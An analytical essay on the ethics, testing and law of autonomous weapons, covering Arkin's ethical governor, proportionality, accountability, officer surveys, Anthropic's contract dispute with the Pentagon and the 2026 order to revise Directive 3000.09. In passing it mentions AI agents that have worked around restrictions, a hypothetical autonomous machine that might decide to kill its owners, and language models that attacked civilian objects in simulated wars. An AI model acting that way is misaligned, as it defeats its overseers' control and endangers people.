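*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a scoring method that DARPA funded and two Lockheed Martin engineers helped to write. The method starts from the claim that a weapon acts ethically and divides this into smaller claims until testers can check each one by observation. The score combines the difficulty of the mission, the weapon's capabilities shown in its design and test documents, and its behaviour in simulation. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it meets the minimum set by a military lawyer. Higher numbers represent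 percentage improvements on that minimum, and letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing harm to civilians.

The method leaves large questions open. One lawful attack is not 20% more lawful than another, so the higher numbers must measure something else, such as civilian deaths avoided, but the paper does not specify what. One letter stands for assurance that the war is just, which a drone could hardly observe. DARPA's definition of "military operational values" also includes following the commander's intent, so a weapon could earn a good combined score by following that intent very well while complying poorly with the law. Testers would do better to report the two separately.

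Arkin and Wagner's paper uses the old convoy scenario as its example. Neither the paper nor DARPA's December 2024 account gives test results.

### Facts the sensors may not supply

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and prominent critic of these weapons, objects that sensors can detect that something is human but not much more. Bellaby repeats the objection in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021), and Lin and colleagues mention Sharkey's example of a child who points an ice cream cone at a patrol robot. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, and drones in Ukraine can already label infantry and civilian minivans. But where fighters wear no uniform, better recognition may still not reveal what a person intends.

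Small errors also add up. If a decision depends on five facts and the sensors get each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, about one decision in ten will rest on at least one false statement (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%).

Another weakness of Arkin's governor is that it treats missing information about targets and protected sites differently. It requires positive evidence that a target is an enemy, so doubt about the target prevents an attack. But it applies a prohibition only if it has evidence of a protected site. If a clinic is missing from the map and the camera does not recognise it, the governor does not apply the prohibition. Designers could instead require evidence that no protected site is nearby, though the drone would then attack much less often.

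Lin and colleagues reply that soldiers also misidentify people, and that a robot without fear is less likely to overreact. Arkin adds that a robot does not have to put its own survival ahead of civilians' lives, so it could move closer for a better look. This is a good argument for a slow patrol robot, but not for a missile already in flight.

Others would confine robots to areas of heavy fighting, assuming that civilians have fled. But some civilians cannot flee, and staying does not make them lawful targets. A third suggestion is to let robots attack only weapons, not the people holding them. Lin and colleagues thought this deserved further study, but the robot would still have to distinguish a rifle from a harmless object such as an ice cream cone.

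### Weighing deaths against military gain

Even with perfect sensors, a robot would still have to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Lin and colleagues ask whether a robot may kill one high-ranking enemy if five civilians would die too, or if the attack would do $10 million of unnecessary damage. The law sets no numerical limit for such cases. They also find it easy to imagine robots matching humans at proportionality, but in that part of their report they mean using no more force than a task needs, which software could plausibly calculate. Comparing civilian deaths with military gain is a different problem because the two have no common unit.

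Arkin's team made up a table for weighing five levels of military importance against four levels of collateral damage. The idea has some merit. American commanders have at times required higher approval for strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. A table is also consistent, and lawyers can inspect it before a war. But the value of destroying a convoy can change within an hour if the commander's plan changes, and then somebody has to update the table.

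The taxi example shows how much such a table can leave out. The governor tries the most effective weapon first and stops as soon as it finds an acceptable option. In the team's invented figures, the bomb has a 90% chance of stopping the convoy and endangers civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A missile has only a 20% chance but endangers civilians only within 20 feet. If each missile's chance of success is independent, firing all four that the drone carries would have a 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, chance of stopping the convoy and would probably spare the taxi.

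The question is then whether another 31 percentage points are worth the lives of the people in the taxi, for a target of fairly low importance. The governor never makes this comparison, because the bomb's expected damage is already within the limit. An engineer could easily program the governor to compare all the weapons, but somebody would still have to decide how many percentage points a life is worth.

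### Learned behaviour and machines with their own reasons

Arkin kept machine learning out of nearly all the governor's ethical components. The one part that adapts can change the rules only between missions, and the operator must be told about every change. This makes the rules easy to verify, but the software that recognises hospitals and soldiers would almost certainly have learned to do so from examples. A reviewer could therefore read the rule that protects hospitals but could not see how the machine recognises a hospital.

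Bellaby doubts that fixed rules could ever be enough, because programmers cannot foresee every situation in a war. The weapon would have to extrapolate from what it has learned, and its behaviour would become less predictable the further it got from familiar cases. Commanders and politicians would still be responsible for its actions, although they could neither control nor reasonably predict them.

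This argument is strong for a weapon that patrols a town but weak for one like the CAPTOR mine, which encountered so few kinds of object in deep water that a short list of rules could cover nearly all of them. Bellaby also objects that no system could guarantee ethical decisions every time, but Arkin and Lin's team wanted only a system that would do better than soldiers.

Bellaby then considers a machine with real autonomy, which could question its instructions and revise its own values. Such a machine might be able to take responsibility for its actions, but nobody could rely on it in battle. If it valued everyone's life equally, it might conclude that killing its owners would do the least harm.

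Arkin's governor avoids this problem because it only matches facts against a list, so people who know both can predict when it will refuse. The objection applies more to Hill and Thompson's disobedience test, which calls for a machine that can judge orders no rule covers. Bellaby thought machines capable of that much reflection were an extremely remote prospect. But AI agents have already worked around restrictions without such reflection, so a machine does not need full autonomy in Bellaby's sense to be unpredictable.

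### What a successful test would have to show

A test could show whether a weapon follows the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do, but not whether killing requires human judgment, which some people think it does even if machines make fewer mistakes.

Military lawyers would first have to judge several hundred cases independently and agree on the right answers. Testers would have no standard for marking any case on which the lawyers disagreed. The share of such cases would also be a useful measure of how much of the law programmers could write as code.

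Testers would then run the weapon through these cases using its own sensors, in places its developers had not seen, against people trying to deceive it. Soldiers would face the same cases with the same information and time. Testers would have to count both the unlawful attacks the weapon made and the lawful attacks it failed to make, so that a weapon that never fired would not pass.

Testers should also run the weapon with the governor off, with the governor given the true facts, and with the governor relying on the weapon's sensors. Suppose that in 1,000 cases where an attack would be unlawful, the weapon attacks 200 times without the governor, 5 times with the true facts, and 80 times with the sensors. These results would mean that the rules worked well and that faulty information caused most of the remaining errors. If soldiers made 60 unlawful attacks in the same cases, the weapon would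 still fail because it made 80, even though the governor had prevented 120.

A pass would apply only to surroundings similar to those in the trial. After each update to the recognition software, testers would have to repeat at least the part of the trial that used the weapon's own sensors.

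## Whether a person should make the decision to kill

Even if a weapon obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do, people could still object to letting it choose whom to kill. Two retired officers have argued that it would be wrong not to use such weapons: T. X. Hammes of the US National Defense University, who was a Marine colonel, and David Deptula, an Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argued in October 2026 that a person must make the decision to kill, at least in close ground combat.

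### The moral case for autonomous weapons

In *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, Hammes (2023) argues from a government's duty to its own people. He can hardly imagine a less ethical decision than sacrificing citizens in a war without giving them the weapons to win. Both armies in Ukraine were already flying hundreds of drones at a time under heavy jamming, and he expected the number to rise to thousands. In his view, only autonomy would let a force use that many at once, so a country that refused it would lose more soldiers and civilians, and perhaps the war.

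On its own, this argument would justify any effective weapon, including poison gas. Hammes also has to show that autonomous weapons are not wrong in themselves, and his main evidence is that armed forces have used them for decades. He cites CAPTOR, Harpy and Quickstrike, a sea mine that selects ships with its own sensors. He adds that a smart mine, which tries to distinguish combatants from civilians, is less likely to hurt civilians than an old one that anybody can set off. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* reports that a co-founder of the arms company Anduril has made a similar point, asking where the moral high ground is in a landmine that cannot tell its victims apart. But most countries have banned anti-personnel mines for that reason, so doing better than a landmine is a low standard.

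Deptula (2024), in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, compares the weapons with soldiers instead. Software does not get tired, hungry or vengeful, and an uncrewed aircraft can circle for hours to confirm a target. More accurate weapons can also use smaller explosions. When he commanded the force policing northern Iraq's no-fly zone in 1998 and 1999, Iraqi troops put air-defence weapons beside sites protected by the law of war. He had pilots attack the air-defence weapons with inert bombs, which contain no explosive. He expects AI to improve such capabilities, but a person thought of this solution and the bombs needed no autonomy, so the example supports the use of precise weapons, which people can also control.

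Deptula also claims that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate because, by definition, they select targets. But a weapon could select a school bus as its target, and the law requires it to select only lawful targets.

In the Belfer Center's *Ethical Imperatives for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Dillon Patterson proposes a clearer standard, that machines must make fewer errors than people doing the same task in similar conditions. This is sensible for a single attack, but autonomy also lets an army attack more often. As a hypothetical example, if soldiers hit the wrong target in 4% of 1,000 attacks and autonomous weapons did so in 2% of 10,000, the machines would have half the error rate but make 200 mistakes instead of 40. Deptula would answer that faster attacks save lives on both sides by ending a war sooner. That may happen when only one side has the advantage, but in Ukraine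 both sides have used drones in huge numbers and the war has gone on.

The lack of anger is also less reassuring than he suggests. Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) points out that some of the most destructive episodes in modern history, including colonial wars and genocide, involved systematic violence. A machine without anger would not commit a massacre in revenge, but it would obey an order to commit one unless its designers had made it refuse.

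### Whether existing rules are enough

Deptula sees no need for new prohibitions, because the Pentagon's directive, its AI principles and the law of war already apply. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* (2026) similarly argues that a commander could give a machine the same three weapons control statuses that set how freely American air-defence crews and ground troops may fire. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. "Weapons tight" also allows fire at targets they have identified as hostile, and "weapons free" allows fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

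These commands determine how certain a shooter must be before firing, but they depend on the shooter identifying the target correctly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 followed its rules of engagement but relied on an incorrect identification of the aircraft.

Deptula opposes a ban because he thinks Russia and China are not inclined to obey the law of war, so a treaty would restrain only the countries that keep their word. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that restraint is a moral achievement when it reduces harm, but may increase harm when it only makes American forces slower and more vulnerable. This is a reasonable objection to giving up a useful weapon unilaterally. It is hard to reconcile with Deptula's confidence in existing law, though, since he also writes that major combatants often ignore it.

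Hammes thinks bans fail, and cites a medieval pope's prohibition of crossbows and the naval treaty of the 1920s. He doesn't mention a closer example, the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. Members of the UN convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons adopted that ban before armies had widely fielded the lasers, and it has largely held. However, blinding lasers were never likely to win a war, and Hammes's claim is about weapons that give a decisive advantage.

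For years the United States used drones mainly to hunt individuals. Analysts had days or weeks to study each target, and senior officers usually consulted lawyers before deciding. Hammes concedes that it was right to refuse autonomous weapons for those missions and would still be right today. His moral case is therefore limited to large wars in which nobody has time to consider each target.

### Ramos's mistake in Afghanistan

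Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls a firefight in August 2009 in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. Twenty hours in, his platoon of Rangers had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire.

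They fired on the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet wounded another and nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

He believes that AI might have prevented the mistake by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but that it should only have informed his decision. He argues that soldiers in close combat have to judge what people intend. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Someone at an upstairs window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Software compares the image with patterns it has learned, and Ramos does not consider that judgment. *Controlling Command*, an essay from Hammes's own university, also argues that AI should complement human judgment, not replace it.

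A machine given only the same reports would probably have fired too, and sooner, so the incident does not show that people judge better than machines. If anything, it supports Deptula and Patterson's argument, because a trained leader with good support made a serious mistake after twenty hours of fighting, and software does not get tired. Legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), objects that critics of these weapons imagine a soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally. Ramos acknowledges that he did not do so in 2009.

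His example also does not illustrate his argument that computers cannot read a stranger's intentions. The mistake was apparently about where friendly troops were, which computers can track well if every soldier carries a working transmitter.

The incident does support a second check that uses different information. Ramos's reports all agreed, but they may not have been independent, since observers who expect the enemy to be close are more likely to see enemies. Suppose that a person and a machine would each wrongly approve 5% of shots at friendly troops or civilians, and that the weapon fires only if both approve. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.25% of these cases. But if each also rejects 10% of genuine enemies, the pair will hold fire against 19% of them (1 − 0.9²), and in a firefight that gets people killed too. Ramos would let the person overrule the machine,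 which avoids some of those deaths but gives up some of the protection.

### Close combat, the sea and the sky

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, in structured airspace and on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse the sensors. On a street there are wrecked vehicles, rubble, civilians moving unpredictably and enemies trying to look like civilians.

This is a useful rough guide, but the deciding factor is who else is there. Even in the sky, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, while some stretches of front line on land have no civilians left.

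Ramos also believes that the limits he describes are permanent. He rejects the view that more data and computing power will overcome them, which he attributes to former Google chief Eric Schmidt and other defence leaders. Yet software that works by matching patterns can still be right more often than a soldier. Language models have attacked civilian objects in simulated wars, which supports Ramos on cities, but only for present software. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warned that the pace of change was a major problem for any rule based on the technology of the day.

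Ramos and Hammes agree more than their titles suggest. Both would presumably accept a mine in deep water and want a person to decide on a strike against one man in a village. They disagree about a large war in a city, where there are too many targets for people to check them all, but so many civilians that leaving targets unchecked is dangerous. In that case, Hammes worries about the soldiers and citizens a slower force would lose, while Ramos worries about the people a machine would misjudge.

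### The dignity of the person killed

Some objections would remain even if machines became more accurate than people. One is that killing someone without any human considering that person's death treats a human being as an object, even when the target is an enemy soldier whom it is lawful to kill. George Orwell recalled that in the Spanish Civil War he chose not to shoot an enemy who was running half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands, because he saw him as a fellow creature. A machine would have correctly classified the man as a lawful target and fired.

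Hammes replies that being killed by a machine is no less dignified than being killed by a tired, angry or prejudiced soldier. This is plausible from the victim's side, but the objection is mainly that the killer should be able to recognise what killing means and decide against it. Hammes also replies that people program and launch the weapon. This does not fully answer the objection either, because those people never considered the individual target, such as the man with the trousers.

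Artillery is a harder problem for the dignity argument. A gun crew firing at a position 20 km away does not consider each person there, and few people think artillery is wrong for that reason. Defenders of the argument can reply that somebody at least decided to attack those troops at that moment. That is nearly true of an autonomous weapon sent against a known position for ten minutes, but not of one that spends hours searching a district for anybody who looks like a fighter. The argument is therefore a better reason to restrict weapons that search wide areas for people than to restrict those that shoot down missiles.

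Writers also disagree about what killing does to the killer. Patterson sees an advantage in autonomy because it could spare soldiers moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or seen something that violates their conscience. Heller, however, describes critics who believe a decision to kill is legitimate only if the person making it can suffer for it. It is hard to see why an army should want its soldiers to suffer. A more persuasive version of the argument is that people who find killing painful are less likely to do it needlessly. Autonomy may not spare soldiers moral injury anyway. *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), by the serving Navy officer Jonathan Alexander, argues that people who work closely with autonomous machines become morally "enmeshed" with them, which may cause injuries of its own.

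### Who answers for a mistake

The accountability objection is that an autonomous weapon could kill civilians unlawfully without anyone being to blame. Suppose a commander orders the use of an approved and well-tested weapon, and it attacks an ambulance for a reason nobody foresaw. The programmers finished their work years ago, the testers followed the rules, and the operator switched the weapon on as ordered. Courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they intended the harm or knew of the danger and went ahead. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but a machine cannot commit a crime, so this rule would not apply.

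Hammes answers that commanders are responsible for what their forces do, and operators for how they use their weapons. He quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross as saying that investigators would normally look at whoever fired the weapon and the officer who gave the order. He thinks they would do the same in cases involving autonomous weapons.

Blaming the people behind an autonomous weapon works well when the outcome is predictable. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Whoever launches such a weapon over civilians is plainly to blame. It is harder to blame someone who launches a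 more selective weapon that kills a civilian after avoiding them a thousand times. Humans programmed that weapon, but this does not show that any of them could have foreseen the death.

The best reply is that soldiers' honest mistakes often go unpunished too. Central Command disciplined nobody after a Patriot missile shot down an F/A-18 in 2003. States also remain liable under international law for what their forces do, even when no court can convict an individual. Autonomy would therefore widen an existing gap in accountability. Marta Bo, replying to Heller, disputes that such gaps are inevitable, with or without AI.

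Accountability also means being able to explain what happened. Patterson argues that machines would improve this, because their recorded data is more reliable than the memory of a soldier under stress. But he admits that deep learning systems are opaque even to their engineers. Ramos could tell his commander what he had believed and why, whereas a machine's record may show what the camera saw and when the weapon fired, but not why the system mistook an ambulance for a truck. Attack drones like those in Ukraine often leave no record.

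In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) observes that responsibility also spreads across designers, operators and policymakers. He proposes naming accountable people for each role and having auditors try to make the software fail, using tests its makers have not seen. Naming someone is fair only if that person has real control. A commander who has seen how the weapon performed in similar terrain, and who is allowed to refuse to use it, can reasonably answer for where and when it operates, but an operator would be a scapegoat if all they knew was that headquarters had approved it.

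Elke Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), thinks the debate should start with whether current decisions are likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than with how to make weapons legally compliant. This is consistent with the possibility that weapons that make fewer errors per attack could still do more harm overall if they lead to more attacks. But no test of a weapon could answer her question, because the answer depends on governments' choices.

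### What officers think

These essays come from people with strong opinions and are weak evidence of what the rest of the profession believes. The best evidence is a survey experiment by Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College. In October 2023 he questioned nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Each officer imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy, then rated how much they trusted nine versions of it, from strong distrust to strong trust. A computer randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, its degree of autonomy, the number of civilian deaths, and who regulated it.

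*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The last column here shows them on the original five-point scale, where 3 is neutral.

| Feature of the technology | Average trust, 0 to 1 | Average trust, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Control shared by person and machine | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 | 3.4 |
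| Highest precision offered | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 | 2.9 |
| International regulation | 0.67 | 3.7 |

Officers trusted fully autonomous technology less than technology under shared control, but on average they still leaned slightly towards trusting it. Full autonomy lowered trust more when the technology carried out strikes. Going from the fewest civilian deaths to the most lowered trust by 0.31, over three times as much as going from shared control to full autonomy (0.09). One officer would accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers, which is a cruder rule than the law's test of proportionality.

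In an article for the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko says the results contradict Hammes and Deptula, who he thinks treat moral concerns as relatively unimportant. That is unfair to both. Their arguments are largely about saving lives, and the officers' strong reaction to civilian deaths fits those arguments quite well. The finding on autonomy fits their arguments less well. The computer assigned features independently, so fully autonomous versions had, on average, the same stated precision and civilian toll as the others, yet they scored lower. Either the officers valued human control for its own sake, or they did not believe the stated figures.

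We cannot tell from the survey which is true, because Lushenko defined trust as an expectation that the technology will perform reliably and did not ask whether using it would be right. Some officers volunteered an opinion anyway, and one wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko wrote that officers may approve weapons they do not trust.

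The study also used a convenience sample, which does not represent the US military. Some random combinations were odd, such as a communications relay that killed civilians. Lushenko has presented the same data as evidence about trust on the battlefield and about trust in AI for strategic decisions. The first description fits better because the scenario mentions an army using a new technology in a war.

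The officers trusted ground, air and space technology about equally, which gives no support to Ramos's distinction. But the survey varied only the platform, not the number of civilians and obstacles around it, which is his concern. The officers' trust also didn't depend on whether China or Russia had adopted the technology. The American public seems to react differently. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions shifted when respondents imagined another country working on them. The poll asked about support rather than trust, so both results could be right.

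Younger people in uniform may be more willing to hand over the decision. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and accepted less accurate versions, especially if those versions contributed most to the mission. The 2025 experiment with West Point cadets is little help here because it tested how cadets used advice, not whether they would let a machine decide.

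Other surveys address the question less directly. Lushenko cites one by Macdonald and Schneider that found American troops responsible for directing air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the result, which in any case concerned drones with human pilots. He also cites a 2025 study of senior British officers, whose attitudes to military AI depended on largely the same factors as those of his American sample.

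A more direct survey question would be whether a person should still approve each attack by a weapon that had made half as many unlawful attacks as soldiers in realistic trials. Officers who believed the trials and cared only about reliability would say no. Those who said yes would have some other reason, such as dignity or accountability, and a follow-up question could identify it.

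## The 2026 order to rewrite the Pentagon's rule

Politicians set the limits on autonomous weapons that officers debate. Brecher, Niemi and Hill called for a revision of Directive 3000.09 in 2016, and President Trump ordered one on 5 June 2026. By then the Pentagon was in a dispute with one of its AI suppliers over who may restrict military AI, and senators were trying to put some of the directive's safeguards into law.

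### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute with the supplier, Anthropic, began over contract terms. The Arms Control Association reports that in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The company rejected changes that would have removed both safeguards.

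Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In a statement in late February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

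Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. Anthropic challenged this in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the government may treat a supplier this way.

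The two sides disagreed less about the weapons themselves than the quarrel suggests. Anthropic's stated objection was that current models are too unreliable, and it would no longer apply once they became reliable enough. The lasting disagreement is about who decides when that has happened. A developer knows a good deal about how its model fails, but it cannot see the mission and is not accountable to voters. The Pentagon also has a strong practical argument that a commander should not need a supplier's permission in the middle of a war. But "any lawful use" is a looser standard than Parnell's assurance. Neither American law nor the directive prohibits autonomous weapons, so the phrase would allow Claude in a drone that hunts for its own targets, provided senior officials approved the drone.

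The refusal would have had little effect on weapons like the attack drones in Ukraine, whose recognition software has to run on a small onboard computer. A model like Claude normally runs in a data centre, so a drone would need a radio link to use it, and jamming removes that link. Such models are more useful to headquarters staff. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Claude and ChatGPT help troops identify likely targets, and that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

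That is one attack every 86 seconds. If ten officers had shared the approvals equally, each would have had about 14 minutes per attack, working without a break. Planners had presumably studied many of the targets beforehand, and the number of people who checked them is not public. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover this work, because people still approve the targets.

### What the memorandum requires

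The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security work. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The first two require agencies to make the most advanced models available without delay, buy from a range of suppliers, and eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which the memorandum does not identify.

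Its third pillar, assurance, directly affects design. No company or adversary may have the ability to block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must ensure this "through contractual clauses or other means".

There is a good military reason for this rule. A supplier that can switch off a missile-defence system from its own offices could leave a base undefended, and so could a hacker who gained control of the switch. The rule removes only the supplier's switch, and the directive still requires operators to be able to turn off a weapon's functions. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault will need approval before correcting it, so somebody in government has to be able to judge the correction quickly.

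The rule plainly bars a model that its maker can disable over the internet, but it is less clear about limits that a company builds in before delivery. It may allow a model trained to refuse certain requests if the maker cannot alter the model afterwards, because the maker has then prevented some uses without keeping any control over the system.

Assurance also requires AI systems to be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action "as needed". A strict reading could exclude weapons that the directive allows, because nobody can monitor a Harpy that has lost contact with its crew, or correct a jammed drone in the last seconds of its flight. But "as needed" also allows a looser reading, in which it is enough to study the results afterwards and fix the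 software before the next mission.

Robustness is an awkward goal for a weapon. The memorandum defines it as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. That is desirable in software that keeps a drone in the air, but software that selects targets may be safer if it stops in unfamiliar surroundings. A drone that was tested in open desert and keeps attacking when it reaches a town might meet the definition and still be very dangerous.

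The fourth pillar keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting their legal obligations, but the obligations it lists concern free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The memorandum mentions precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians" as a benefit of AI and requires compliance with applicable laws. It does not repeat the directive's standard of appropriate levels of human judgment.

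Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. They can make exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but a company with similar terms could lose its contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the four pillars will become contract requirements. A drone manufacturer would then have to check the terms of every AI model in its product.

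### The overdue directive

The memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. By early December the Pentagon had published no revised text, so the 2023 version was still the public rule. An unpublished revision is possible, although Congress requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which could contain instructions that outsiders will not see. Nobody outside the government can enforce the deadline in court, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights.

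The memorandum's timetable was odd because it made the directive due a month before the standard AI testing methods it would presumably rely on, which were due after 120 days. A plan for a national security AI test range was due at the same time as the directive, but the range depends on money from Congress. Waiting for the testing methods would be a sensible reason for the directive's delay, but officials have not given that explanation.

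The memorandum gives little detail about what the new version should contain. The new version must lead to "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and it must be consistent with the four pillars. Officials could keep every requirement but make the senior review faster, perhaps by setting a deadline for each approval. They could also exempt more weapons from the review, or change what designers must build in, such as limits of time and area. A call to remove barriers to deployment fits the first two options most naturally, and only the third would directly change a design limit.

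After this revision, the secretary must review the directive every year. CSIS notes that the Pentagon has never before had a fixed schedule for revising it. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be outdated within six months, which would make even a yearly review too slow. He is right about rules for particular software, but much less so about a requirement that a weapon stop searching after a set time. That requirement makes as much sense for the CAPTOR mine of 1979 as for a drone with the latest recognition software.

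Frequent changes also cause trouble for designers. If a weapon takes four years to go from its first senior review to its second, officials will reconsider the rule about four times in that period. A manufacturer could meet every requirement at the first review and fail the second, or spend money on a safeguard that the Pentagon later drops. Officials could avoid this by reviewing the technical guidance every year but changing the basic requirements only when there is evidence against them.

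### Whether speed will cost safety

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth with six questions. He worried about a revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing, or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment over the use of force. He asked how the department would prevent friendly fire, whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether anyone in its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group worked on reducing civilian harm.

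Gallego's most original concern was that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident. Suppose an American base in an allied country relies on an autonomous air-defence weapon. An enemy learns which radar signals the software mistakes for a missile and makes a civilian aircraft appear to match them. The weapon shoots the aircraft down, and the angry host government closes the base, so the enemy has removed it without an attack.

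This is a plausible reason to test weapons against deception, as the directive already requires. It is less certain that the United States would lose a base over a single accident. Britain stayed in the 2003 war after a Patriot battery killed two of its airmen, though a government that had lost civilians might react differently. Gallego gave no example of an enemy attempting such a plan, and he asked whether the Pentagon had studied the possibility.

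He also told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war, which was Hurst's concern in 2016. Stan (2026), in *Trump signs NSPM-11 to rush AI into military, block China*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on safety gaps.

The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents speed and safety as compatible, promising the most advanced systems together with responsible use. The memorandum argues that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors used AI with little regard for human oversight. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* defends the order as a way to keep an advantage over rival powers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a decisive shift from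 putting governance first to putting speed first.

The complaint about bureaucracy lacks an example, since neither the memorandum nor the public record identifies an autonomous weapon that the senior review delayed. The review is laborious, though, and some designers may have avoided it. The claim about competitors is also too sweeping. Russia has kept experimenting with drones that choose targets, even after civilians were hurt, but Chinese officers and engineers have published many of the same worries about losing control as their American counterparts.

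Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 version, is calmer than Gallego. He told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology, and that he was not especially concerned about an update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. His willingness to see the rule rewritten is notable because he has an interest in defending his own work. But his trust is justified only if commanders know how reliable a weapon is. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army trusted Patriot more than it should have, despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

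### Software that picks targets for people

NOTUS also quotes a Pentagon official who said that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and it permits both supervised and unsupervised autonomous weapons. If the official were right, the Pentagon's policy would already be stricter than the one many campaigners complain about. Some officials evidently still misunderstand the directive, as Horowitz found they did before the 2023 revision.

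*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) addresses disagreement about terms and argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. In the Anthropic dispute, the company's terms excluded "fully autonomous weapons", but the directive has no category of that name. A supervised ship's gun is an autonomous weapon system under the directive, yet few people would call it fully autonomous. A company and the Pentagon could therefore agree to the same wording and still disagree about which weapons it covers.

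CSIS wants a larger change, in which the Pentagon would treat the software that runs a whole attack as a weapon system. Such an attack might use four products from four companies. The first finds trucks in drone video, the second ranks them, the third assigns a drone to each, and the fourth keeps the drone on its truck. No single product both selects and engages a target, so each company can reasonably deny that it makes an autonomous weapon. But if nobody approves the choice of target at any stage, the four together do exactly what the directive's definition describes.

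The directive could be read to cover that combination already, but a procurement office that buys only the ranking software may see no reason to submit it for review. A definition that covered the combination, as the United Nations expert group's description does, would help.

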